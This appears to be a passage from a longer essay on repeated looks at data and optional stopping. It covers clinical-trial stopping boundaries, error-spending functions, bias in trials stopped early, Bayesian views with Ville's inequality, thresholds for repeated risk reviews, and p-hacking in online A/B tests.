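The simplest remedy is to decide on the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. McPherson calculated that an investigator who plans ten looks should require significance at the 1.07% level each time to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The level is about 2.9% for two looks and 1.6% for five. Treating the looks as independent would give 0.5% for ten looks, which is stricter than necessary because successive looks share data. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, tested the correction on 10,000 simulated trials of a useless treatment, with ten looks each. The false-positive rate was 19% without the correction and 5% with it.

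This approach, often called the Pocock rule, makes it harder to detect a treatment that works, so the trial may need to enrol more patients. In the textbook chapter's example, a trial designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation needs 168 patients if the data are analysed only once, at the end. The maximum rises to 184 with two looks, 200 with five and 220 with ten. The rule also means that a trial fails if its result at the last planned look is at the 3% level, although the same data would have been significant if nobody had looked earlier.

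O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes later. With K planned looks, the threshold for z at look k is

c√(K/k),

where c is a constant that keeps the overall rate at 5%. For five looks, c is 2.04. In terms of significance levels, the thresholds are about 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.85%, 2.3% and 4.2%. The formula amounts to requiring the same running total at every look, which is very hard to reach with a fifth of the patients. Because the final threshold is close to 5%, the early looks take little away from the final analysis.

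The table compares the two rules for a trial with three looks, using the textbook chapter's calculations. Sizes are relative to a trial with one analysis and the same 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect.

| Rule | Maximum size | Average size if the treatment works as hoped | Average size if it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold | 115% | 72% | 114% |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 102% | 80% | 101% |

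A constant threshold ends successful trials sooner but makes unsuccessful ones larger. Skovlund suggests that O'Brien and Fleming's method is widely used mainly because it barely reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. The method also prevents investigators from stopping after a few patients unless the difference is enormous.

### Spending an error allowance

Both rules assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but real committees don't always keep to such a schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart attack survivors. Its monitoring committee planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. At the sixth, z for the difference in deaths was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the committee ended the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that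 the committee had met by the calendar, so the number of new deaths between meetings varied. They also asked how the boundary would have changed if the committee had wanted an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets developed the error-spending function in response. Before the trial, investigators set a total error allowance, usually 5%, and decide how much of it they may have used by each stage. DeMets and Lan measure progress by the information fraction t, which is the number of patients or deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. The spending function α(t) starts at zero and reaches the full allowance at t = 1.

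In the simplest case, α(t) = 5% × t. If the committee first looks when 30% of the expected deaths have occurred, it may use 1.5% and sets its threshold accordingly. If it next looks at 50%, it may use another 1%, so it sets the new threshold to give a useless treatment a 1% chance of not crossing the threshold at the first look and then crossing the new one at the second. The remaining 2.5% is available for later looks. The committee may hold an unscheduled meeting, but it has to draw on the same 5%.

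The shape of the function determines how cautious the early looks are. A function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. By the halfway point it has released only 0.56% of the 5%. A function that imitates the constant threshold has released 3.1%.

A committee could try to exploit this flexibility by meeting more often when the results approach the boundary. According to DeMets and Lan, this has little effect with the commonly used functions, even if the committee looks more than twice as often. They also cite a study of the worst case, in which someone who did their best to abuse a spending function could double the false-positive rate.

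The error allowance is used up when the trial reaches its planned size, so none is left if investigators then enrol more patients because the result was disappointing. For the same reason, the method doesn't cover experiments with no planned end. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that no constant significance requirement can work in such experiments, and designers of online experiments use other methods. Many Bayesian statisticians reject correcting for repeated looks at the data at all, an objection the next section discusses.

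### An allowance for repeated risk reviews

An institution that keeps reconsidering a dangerous step could use the same idea. It might allow a 1% chance of wrongly approving the step at the first review, 0.5% at the second and 0.25% at the third, halving the chance at each later review. The total never exceeds 2%, however many reviews it holds. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the limit holds whether or not the reviews share errors.

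In the normal model, with errors of standard deviation 1, the institution would set its thresholds for a step whose true value is zero, because any harmful step is even less likely to pass. The estimate would have to exceed 2.33 at the first review, 2.58 at the second, 2.81 at the third and 4.11 at the tenth. These thresholds would keep the chance of ever approving the step worth −1 below 0.1%, whereas a memoryless reviewer with fresh errors has an 87% chance of approving it within twelve reviews.

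This protection also makes good projects less likely to pass. A step worth +1 passes an ordinary single review 84% of the time. With the halving allowance and a memoryless reviewer, it has a 9% chance of passing the first review and only a 22% chance of ever passing. The effect is smaller for much better projects: a step worth +3 has a 75% chance of passing the first review and a 96% chance of passing one of the first three. Reserving some of the allowance for later reviews also lowers the chance of passing the first. An institution that knew it would hold just one review could use the whole 2% on it, which would raise the +1 step's chance from 9% to 15%.

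Pooling the estimates helps, but halving the allowance at each review tightens the thresholds too quickly for a modestly good project. The average estimate must exceed 2.33 after one review, 1.44 after five and 1.30 after ten, and the requirement never falls below about 1.18. A project worth +1 may therefore never pass, however much evidence accumulates. An allowance of 2%/(k(k + 1)) at review k fixes this by shrinking more slowly. The allowances begin 1%, 0.33%, 0.17% and 0.1%, and still add up to 2%, but the required average keeps falling towards zero and drops below 1 at the fourteenth review. If each review's error is fresh, the +1 project is more likely than not to have passed by then and is certain to pass eventually.

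The chance of error at each review is harder to know. In a trial, random assignment lets investigators calculate how much the groups would differ by luck. Someone assessing a new technology cannot make that calculation, and a blind spot could make the true chance of error far higher than 1% at every review. The arithmetic is correct only if each review's chance of error includes errors shared across reviews as well as noise new to that review. The halving schedule allows an error chance of only 0.002% at the tenth review. Few reviewers could credibly claim that accuracy, so in practice the allowance would run out after a handful of reviews. The institution would also need a rule for deciding when a repaired project counts as new, since each new project receives its own 2% allowance.

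### Trials stopped early for benefit

Even if a stopping boundary controls the false-positive rate, the estimated benefit tends to be too high when a trial crosses it, because of the winner's curse.

Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, reviewed 143 such trials. On average, the trials had enrolled 63% of the planned patients. They stopped after a median of one interim analysis, when a median of 66 patients had had the outcome being studied, such as a death or a heart attack. The median risk ratio was 0.53, so the treatment appeared to cut the risk almost in half. Trials with fewer of these events reported larger benefits, and none with more than 195 events reported a risk ratio below 0.50. In 48 of the trials, the investigators either used no statistical stopping method or didn't specify one.

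Trials that stop early may report large benefits because their treatments are very good. To test this, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, matched on 63 medical questions. The risk ratio in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show 43%. On 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to it once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events.

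Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in the medical journal *JAMA*. Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison sorted trials by their results. Trials with lucky data stop and those with unlucky data continue, so the two groups would differ even if the trials were accurate as a whole. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that averaging all the trials gives nearly the right answer, and that leaving out the stopped ones would create bias.

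Suppose many people each toss a fair coin, stopping if it lands heads and tossing once more if it lands tails. Those who stop after one toss have 100% heads, and those who toss twice average 25%. On average, out of every four people, two get heads and stop, one gets tails then heads, and one gets two tails. That makes three heads in six tosses, so all the tosses together give the true figure of 50% even though neither group does. This is because stopping early affects how many times each person tosses but not the chance of heads on any toss.

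The average has to weight each person's share of heads by their number of tosses. A simple average of the shares is 62.5%, because it gives someone with one toss as much weight as someone with two. The simulations in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* show the same problem. With a true effect of 0.35 and up to ten looks, the unweighted average of all the trials' estimates was 0.45. Reviews of medical evidence usually give larger trials more weight, which removes most of the excess.

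Later work supports the objectors on this point. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that combining all trials gives an unbiased estimate, while leaving out those that stopped early makes treatments look worse than they are. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* reports that they estimated this bias at roughly 10–20% for adequately sized trials with one look at the halfway point. Part of the gap that Bassler and colleagues measured therefore arose because their comparison group underestimated the treatment effect.

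Bassler and colleagues replied that the gap remained when they compared the stopped trials with all the trials together, although the ratio was then 0.85 instead of 0.71. They also argued that real evidence departs from the theory, because journals favour impressive results and an apparent success can discourage further trials, leaving less data to correct it. Some of the same researchers later worked with Walter, Guyatt and colleagues on *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* (2019). They found that the overall bias from having a stopping rule is usually below 10% of the true benefit. They accepted that pooling can recover an essentially unbiased estimate, but warned that a trial that actually stops early may be quite misleading.

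The two sides were largely answering different questions. Stopping rules cause little bias when someone combines every trial of a treatment. But a doctor who acts on one trial that has just stopped early should expect a smaller benefit than the one reported. An institution that has just received its first "yes" after several refusals is in the same position as the doctor, because it has no large collection of similar decisions over which the error could average out.

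Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, estimated the size of the correction by simulating a million typical trials with one interim look. Among those that stopped, the median observed reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Simulated trials that ran to completion without an interim look also overstated the benefit when their results were significant, but by less, with an observed reduction of 32% and a true reduction of 27%. In large trials that stopped early, the observed reduction was 28% and the true reduction was 26%. Liu and Garrison recommend waiting for at least 250 events in trials of this kind. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a harmful treatment, so a strict threshold prevented most mistaken approvals of harmful drugs, even though it left the benefits exaggerated.

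An exaggerated benefit can still lead to a bad decision when a treatment has serious side effects. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* describes a 2001 trial of activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, that stopped early because the drug appeared to reduce deaths. A later trial did not confirm the benefit and raised concerns about bleeding, but the drug was still recommended for several years before it was withdrawn from the market in 2010–11. *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial* (2016) found later trials on a similar question for only about half of the trials stopped early for benefit.

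## Does optional stopping mislead a Bayesian who remembers everything?

Investigators who correct for repeated looks at their data need stricter thresholds or larger trials. Many Bayesian statisticians think no correction is necessary. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior as data arrive. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, held that researchers may properly keep collecting data until they have settled the point or lost patience. Frank Anscombe took the same view of clinical trials that year. If they were right, a decision-maker who keeps every past estimate could review a risky step as often as it liked.

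### Why the stopping rule drops out

The Bayesian case rests on the likelihood principle. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. According to the principle, data bear on the choice between hypotheses only through the likelihoods of those hypotheses, so results that might have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

Suppose two doctors each see six recoveries among 100 patients. One had planned to treat 100 patients, and the other had planned to stop at the sixth recovery. If each patient recovers with probability p, the likelihood in both cases is

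C × p⁶(1 − p)⁹⁴.

The constant C counts the orders in which the results could have come. It is smaller for the second doctor, whose last patient had to be a recovery, but it doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when we compare values of p. Two doctors with the same prior should therefore reach the same conclusion. Some classical estimates do depend on the plan. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records a 1959 discussion in which Bartlett noted that the unbiased estimate of p is 6/100 under the first plan and 5/99 under the second.

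A rule such as "stop when the result looks good" cancels in the same way, because it depends only on data that the analyst already has. The cancellation requires a complete record. If a manufacturer discards a failing drug test, the likelihood of the remaining data depends on how the manufacturer chose what to keep.

Leonard Savage told the 1959 meeting that he had learned the principle from George Barnard in 1952 and had at first thought it scandalous. Barnard had originally argued that a stopping rule is an intention in the experimenter's head, which nobody judging the experiment can see. By 1959 he had narrowed the claim. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among specified hypotheses, but he thought it was relevant when judging whether data fit a single hypothesis with no stated rival. If someone tests for extrasensory perception until the result reaches the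 one-in-ten-thousand level, he said, one should look at how long it took.

In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) rejects the argument from intentions. An experimenter who tries again and again does something different from one who fixes the sample size, and is more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist. The statistician I. J. Good liked to joke that users of significance tests can cheat by stopping while they are ahead. Mayo replied that such users must report the error rate of the whole procedure, whereas Bayesians are free to ignore the repeated attempts.

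A complete record limits how much optional stopping can mislead, even for someone who shares Mayo's concern. Bather (1987), in *Stopping rules and observed significance levels*, imagines an investigator who ran four independent tests, with significance levels of 0.04, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.05, and stopped once they felt convinced. If the number of tests had been fixed in advance, the combined level would be 0.0013. Without a stated stopping rule, the lowest level Bather can justify is 0.0046, which is about three and a half times higher but still fairly strong evidence.

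### The limit on misleading evidence

Peter Armitage, whose work on repeated testing the previous section described, accepted the mathematics at the 1959 meeting but drew the opposite conclusion. If an experimenter deliberately stops once the data have strayed far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked whether a persistent experimenter could also be sure of pushing a Bayesian's posterior as far as desired.

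Savage answered that an experimenter can no more be sure of misleading a Bayesian by choosing when to stop than build a perpetual-motion machine. In his example, an urn contains either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to convince an observer that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio in favour of red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so red draws must outnumber black draws by three, which makes the ratio 27. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is 1 in 27, even with no limit on the number of draws.

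The general result is Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville. If a hypothesis is false and its rival is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever favours the false one by a factor of k is at most 1/k. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) sets out the main steps of the proof, which treats the ratio as a gambler's money:

1. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and each observation multiplies the money by the probability of that observation under the false hypothesis divided by its probability under the true one.
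2. The average multiplier is exactly 1. In the mostly black urn, it is 3 a quarter of the time and 1/3 the rest of the time, and 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. The game is therefore fair.
3. No rule for quitting can raise the average takings from a fair game that starts with 1 unit and never goes into debt.
4. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching k. If the chance of getting there is P, the average takings are at least kP, so kP cannot exceed 1.

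For one fixed number of observations, the same limit follows from Markov's inequality, an elementary fact about averages. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's to all times at once. The actual probability is often below the limit because the ratio moves in jumps and overshoots k. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) mentions a test with a nominal 5% limit whose true false-positive rate might be 3.2%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) nevertheless calls the limit "quite tight" in practice.

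Ville's inequality seems to clash with the earlier result that an experimenter who tests for ever is certain to pass any fixed significance threshold. The two are consistent because a fixed threshold stands for less and less evidence as data accumulate. Suppose one hypothesis is that the mean is zero, and the other is that nature drew it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For observations with variance 1, the likelihood ratio against zero, as given by de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, is equivalent to

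exp(nz² / 2(n + 1)) / √(n + 1),

where n is the number of observations and z is the usual test statistic. To bring this ratio to 20, z must reach 3.0 after 10 observations, 3.3 after 100 and 3.9 after 10,000. The random peaks of z grow too slowly to keep up, and at 10,000 observations they are around 2.1. If an experimenter finally gets z up to 1.96 at that point, a significance test rejects the hypothesis of no effect at the 5% level, but the likelihood ratio favours it by about 15 to 1.

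### When a conclusion is foregone

A similar argument applies to the posterior probability. Before new data arrive, a Bayesian's expected posterior equals their current probability, since otherwise they would already have a reason to change it. Someone who gives a hypothesis probability p therefore sees at most a p/q chance of ever raising it to a higher value q, so no stopping rule can guarantee in advance that they will reach q. Starting from 50%, the chance of ever reaching 95% is at most 53%, and most of that chance comes from cases in which the hypothesis is true.

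This argument fails if the prior's probabilities do not add up to one. Statisticians often use a flat prior, which treats every value from minus to plus infinity alike and so has an infinite total. With such a prior, the 95% interval for a mean is the same as the classical one, so an experimenter who samples until the interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the mean is zero. Mayo reports that the Bayesians Berger and Wolpert conceded that this stopping rule would lead a Bayesian to perceive a non-zero mean, but maintained that it was misleading only from a frequentist viewpoint. Savage had told Armitage that the answer was no "under any interpretation", which is too strong if the interpretations include flat priors.

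A proper prior, which adds up to one, limits the chance of being misled only on average. Savage considered an observer with a broad prior around zero, and an experimenter who samples until the odds that the mean is positive are ten times what they were. Averaged over the negative values in the observer's prior, the experimenter's chance of reaching those odds is at most a tenth. But Savage conceded that if the mean is only slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to reach them. He did not think this counted against the method, because the observer was very sure from the start that the mean was not close to zero. David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the question. Savage agreed that it might misrepresent someone's real opinion, and said that person should then choose a better prior.

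### Priors chosen for convenience

In practice, many Bayesians take a standard prior from a textbook or software. De Heide and Grünwald tested how optional stopping affects them. They began by repeating an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who simulated tens of thousands of data sets, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn at random from the prior. He stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds were accurate, since among data sets with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival. Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

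De Heide and Grünwald then calculated the odds with the same prior but no longer drew the effects from it. Their example was a fertiliser that raises the mean height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres, with a variance of 1. The odds were still roughly right at a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping they were markedly too high in experiments that stopped early.

The prior in that example was a Cauchy distribution, a common default with very long tails. Applied to a field of corn, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser will add at least 6 metres to the average plant. Under another popular default prior, for the bias of a coin, it is worth taking a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin lands the same way at least 99% of the time and loses a dollar if the coin is within one percentage point of fair. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians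 who used the prior, and most declined it.

Some default priors also depend on the design of the experiment. In a study of plants given different doses, for example, one default prior for regression changes shape with the number of plants and their doses. A researcher who planned to use 40 plants but stops at 23 therefore has two possible priors and no principled way to choose between them. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that someone who truly believes their prior can stop whenever they like, but that optional stopping makes conclusions more sensitive to a poorly chosen prior.

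Their criticism does not affect one guarantee. If the hypothesis under test is a single precise claim, such as "the mean is zero" with a known variance, Ville's inequality limits the false-positive rate whatever prior the analyst puts on the alternatives. But "this step is harmful" covers every negative value from trivial to catastrophic, so for risk reviews the guarantee again holds only on average over the prior. It therefore depends on whether the prior resembles the steps that actually come up.

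### The pooling reviewer's risk

Suppose the true values of possible steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each review adds independent noise with variance 1. After n reviews whose estimates sum to S, a reviewer who pools them expects the step to be worth S/(n + 1). The prior pulls this figure towards zero but never changes its sign. If the reviewer wants to do more good than harm, they therefore go ahead the first time S is positive.

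Ville's inequality gives no protection here. The reviewer acts as soon as the odds are better than even, which corresponds to k = 1, and the inequality then limits the risk to 100%. The actual risk is much lower: the last section put it at 20% for a step worth −1. That figure comes from the theory of random walks. For a step that does harm of size h, so that V* = −h, Janssen and van Leeuwaarden (2007), in *On Lerch's transcendent and the Gaussian random walk*, give a formula for the chance that the sum never becomes positive. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of a mistaken go over endless reviews:

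1 − exp(−Σ Φ(−h√n)/n).

The sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Φ(−h√n) is the chance that the first n estimates add up to a positive number. For h = 1, the first three terms are 0.159, 0.039 and 0.014, and the whole series sums to 0.222. Since exp(−0.222) is 0.80, the risk is 20%. It has already reached 18.5% by the second review and 19.4% by the third.

| True value of the step | One review | Memoryless, 12 reviews | Pooling, endless reviews |
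|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 99.9% | 87% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 99% | 47% |
| −1 | 16% | 87% | 20% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 24% | 2.4% |

The high figure for pooling in the first row is an example of Savage's case of a slightly negative mean, where mistakes are frequent but small. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is 0.09 at −0.1, 0.24 at −0.5, 0.20 at −1 and 0.05 at −2, so a pooling reviewer's expected loss is largest for moderately harmful steps.

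Remembering past reviews cannot correct an error that all the reviews share. If half the error variance is shared, a reviewer who pools every review has about a 23% risk of going ahead at V* = −1. In about 8% of cases, the shared error is larger than the harm, so the running average settles above zero and the reviewer is certain to go ahead.

The prior matters too. If the steps that reach this reviewer are worth −1 on average, it should act only if its estimates add up to more than 1. That would cut the risk at the first review from 15.9% to 2.3%. A reviewer loses this protection if it assumes that steps are as likely to be good as bad merely because zero is a convenient midpoint.

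A pooling reviewer can also require stronger evidence. Suppose a step is worth either +1 or −1. The likelihood ratio in favour of +1 is exp(2S), so a reviewer who requires a ratio of 50 waits until S exceeds 1.96. By Ville's inequality, the harmful step has at most a 2% chance of ever passing. The good step has a 17% chance of passing at the first review and at least a 91% chance by the fifth, and it is certain to pass eventually. Under the halving error allowance in the last section, which also capped the risk at 2%, a memoryless reviewer had only a 22% chance of ever approving the good step. The new rule does better because it pools the estimates and is designed to block a specific harm. It is much weaker against milder harms, and a step worth −0.1 would have about a 60% chance of passing eventually.

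### A higher threshold for a reviewer without a memory

An institution that can't pool its reviews, perhaps because it has lost the old assessments, can raise the threshold for each one. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best constant threshold for several actors who cannot communicate, using the same prior and noise as above. Each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two actors, and above 1 if there are four. The same thresholds apply to a memoryless reviewer who plans two or four reviews, because in both cases the step goes ahead if any one estimate exceeds the threshold.

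To see where the 0.54 threshold comes from, suppose one of two reviews gives an estimate of exactly 0.54. That estimate alone implies an expected value of 0.27, because the prior and the estimate carry equal weight. Learning that the other review came out below 0.54 lowers the expected value to zero. With any lower threshold, the reviewer would approve some steps that it should expect to be harmful, given that the other review fell below the threshold.

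With four reviews and a threshold of 1, the chance of wrongly approving a step with V* = −1 is 8.8%, compared with 50% at a threshold of zero. A step worth +1 is approved 94% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single ordinary review, so extra reviews help a reviewer who adjusts the threshold for them. But the reviewer has to keep to the planned number of reviews. If the reviewer holds twelve reviews but uses the threshold meant for four, the risk at V* = −1 rises to 24%, and it approaches 100% if the reviews never end.

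### Learning from earlier refusals

The first section mentioned a different answer to the curse, in which rational actors ask why nobody else has acted. A simple model shows how much the answer should move them. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common and each of n actors forms an impression that is right with probability a. If one actor's impression is favourable and the other n − 1 held back because theirs were not, the probability that the step is good is

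1 / (1 + (a/(1 − a))^(n−2)).

With five actors who are right 75% of the time, this is 1 in 28, or 3.6%, so the actor should hold back.

Among strangers, this reasoning fails if everyone follows it. If all the actors hold back regardless of their impressions, they learn nothing from each other's inaction, so each may as well trust a favourable impression after all. The stable solution is for each to act on a favourable impression only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time with fifteen actors and the same accuracy. The group then takes a harmful step 43% of the time, compared with 99% if the actors simply follow their impressions and 25% for one actor alone.

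A single actor with good records avoids this difficulty. If a fifth review is favourable after four refusals, the probability that the step is good is again 3.6%, and no change of strategy can alter the results of the first four reviews. An actor that held fifteen such reviews and followed the majority would approve a harmful step only 1.7% of the time. The argument therefore works better for one actor than for many, so long as the reviews' errors are independent. It does not help when the first review is favourable, because there are no earlier refusals to take into account.

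### Waiting before an irreversible step

A pooling reviewer who goes ahead at the first positive average still acts too soon if the step is irreversible and another review is available. The table below compares four rules, using the same prior and noise as before and assuming that neither reviewing nor waiting reduces the value achieved. Each figure is the rule's average value as a percentage of the average achieved by someone who knew every step's true value.

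| Rule | 1 review | Up to 2 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at the first estimate above zero | 71% | 71% | 58% |
| Go at the first estimate above the adjusted threshold | 71% | 77% | 82% |
| Go at the first running average above zero | 71% | 76% | 78% |
| Hold every review, then go if the average is above zero | 71% | 82% | 89% |

Even with unlimited reviews, going ahead at the first positive average achieves only 79%, less than holding two reviews and deciding once at the end. With four reviews, it also does worse than the memoryless reviewer with a raised threshold. The pooling reviewer remembers every refusal but stops reviewing as soon as the average turns positive, so never sees the later estimates that would have made it negative again.

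Suppose the first estimate is 0.2, which gives the step an expected value of 0.1. A reviewer who must decide immediately should go ahead. But if the reviewer waits for a second estimate and proceeds only if the average of the two is positive, the expected value rises to 0.22, because the second review may prevent a mistake. Waiting helps most when the average so far is near zero. If the first estimate is 2, a second review adds only about 0.001 to the expected value.

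Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the economic version of this argument in 1974, about developments that permanently destroy a natural environment. A developer who expects to learn more should subtract the value of being able to decide later from the expected benefit of building now. An expected benefit just above zero is then too small to justify building.

Reviews take resources, and delaying a good step postpones its benefits, so the reviewer needs a rule for when to stop reviewing. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s. As *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (2022) explains, the best rule for a Bayesian has two thresholds. The decision-maker takes one action if the probability of the favourable state is above the upper threshold, takes the other action if it is below the lower one, and keeps learning in between. The gap between the thresholds narrows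 as learning becomes more burdensome, and disappears if the burden is great enough.

In the example with at most one more review, suppose that holding that review reduces the payoff by 0.05. The reviewer should then proceed at once if the first estimate is above 0.64, abandon the step if it is below −0.64, and hold the second review otherwise. The lower threshold makes a clear "no" as final as a clear "yes". A reviewer who reopens every refusal has removed the lower threshold, and one who proceeds at the first positive average has lowered the upper threshold to zero.

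Anscombe applied the same reasoning to medicine. In his model, which *Anscombe's model for sequential clinical trials revisited* (2018) re-examines, the aim is to do the best for a fixed number of patients, including those in the trial and those who receive the chosen treatment afterwards. A longer trial makes the final choice more reliable but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it. Anscombe thus agreed with Armitage that it matters when a trial stops, but he thought the stopping time should depend on the consequences for patients rather than on the false-positive rate.

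Wald's two thresholds apply to a decision-maker with a single prior. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* considers someone who is unsure which prior to use and judges each choice by the plausible prior under which it does worst. When the range of plausible priors is modest, this person tends to keep gathering evidence well after a Bayesian would have stopped. When the range is wide, they may stop too early because they foresee that their later self would search for too long. An institution that is deeply unsure of its starting assumptions could therefore decide hastily because it fears endless review.

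## Online experiments: stopping when the result looks good

Online experiments resemble clinical trials, but they often lack a planned end or a committee that controls who sees the interim results. In an A/B test, software randomly shows each visitor either the current version of a web page (the baseline) or a variation. The company compares how often the two groups click or buy. Anyone with access can check the results at any time and end the test. Each check is a look, and adopting the variation is a "go".

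*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the dashboard that Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, showed its customers in 2014. It displayed each version's conversion rate (the share of visitors who took the desired action) and the variation's lift (its percentage improvement over the baseline). It also gave a "chance to beat baseline", calculated as 100% minus the p-value. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the variation were no better than the baseline. The dashboard labelled the variation a winner when its chance to beat baseline reached 95%, and a loser when it fell to 5%. A chart showed how this figure had changed since the test began, and customers didn't have to set an end date.

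In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) reproduce a dashboard from a test that compared a page with itself. The line on the dashboard still rose above 95% at one point, so a customer who was watching could have declared a winner. They calculate that constantly watching the results can more than double the false-positive rate in a test with 10,000 observations.

### Who stops at a good result

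Berman and colleagues looked for optional stopping in 2,101 Optimizely experiments from 916 customer accounts, all begun in April 2014. They had each experiment's daily results, so they knew what customers could see when deciding whether to continue. They compared days when the confidence figure was just below 89.5% with days when it was just above. The dashboard rounded to whole percentages, so customers saw either 89% or 90%, although the evidence was practically the same. They used this comparison because a tendency to stop at high confidence would prove little by itself, since a well-planned test of a real effect should also end with a strong result. Where there was a clear jump at this threshold, the odds of stopping that day typically rose five- to eightfold.

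They estimate that 57% of the customers whose tests came within about one percentage point of this threshold were stopping because of it. A revised version from December 2018, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, raises the figure to 73%. Both percentages look more solid than the evidence behind them. Berman and colleagues tried 15 ranges around each threshold and fitted both straight lines and curves. The jump was significant at the 10% level in 9 of 29 estimates for the 90% threshold and 5 of 29 for the 95% threshold. The significant estimates did cluster where they should, in narrow ranges for straight lines and wider ones for curves.

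The rate at which customers stopped tests jumped when the chance to beat baseline reached 90% or 95%, but on the losing side it jumped only at 1%. A promising result therefore ended the test much sooner than a discouraging one. The model in the first section depends on this same asymmetry between "yes" and "no".

The false discovery rate, the share of declared effects that are not real, rose moderately among customers who stopped this way, from 33% to 42%, or to 40% in the revised version. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that variations with no effect cross the threshold at its nominal rate, but optional stopping makes them cross it more often. Most of the false discoveries would have occurred anyway, since about 73% of the variations had no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which covers 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, also attributes high false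 discovery rates mainly to the large share of ineffective ideas, about 70%.

Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found essentially no optional stopping in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. If people stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, final p-values should cluster just under 0.05, and they did not. An earlier version, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), describes a dashboard that seemed likely to encourage early stopping, because it changed a result from "pending" to "actionable" at 95% confidence. The earlier version also estimates that if firms had intended to stop at the first significant daily reading in 30% of experiments, its method would have detected this about 95% of the time. The detection rate would have been 76% if they had intended to do so in 20% of experiments, and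 only about a fifth if in 10%.

The two groups of customers had different reasons to be careful. Optimizely offered a free service for at least part of the period, while every firm in Miller and Hosanagar's data paid a monthly fee. Berman and colleagues measured whether visitors clicked on anything, and Miller and Hosanagar mainly measured purchases, where a mistake is more likely to lose the firm money. Clicks are also more frequent than purchases, so click tests reach significance more easily.

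The studies also examined different thresholds. Optimizely's 90% corresponds to a p-value of 0.20 in a two-sided test, while the 2020 version looked at 0.05. A pile-up of p-values just under 0.05 also requires frequent checks. Someone who checks once a week may see the p-value go straight from 0.20 to 0.01, and stopping then doesn't add to the pile-up.

Incentives probably explain more than inexperience. In Berman and colleagues' data, media companies were more likely to stop at the threshold and high-tech companies less likely, but experience with the platform made no difference. For example, an advertising agency that tests its own campaign for a client gains from reporting a win even if the client gains nothing.

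A team may also adjust a failed variation and run a new experiment, a kind of repetition that neither study counts. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) call this a common case in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*. Each new experiment has new visitors, so a team that ignores the earlier failures is close to a memoryless reviewer. If none of the adjustments has any effect, ten such experiments are about twice as likely to produce a false positive as ten looks at a single growing data set.

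### A score that permits constant watching

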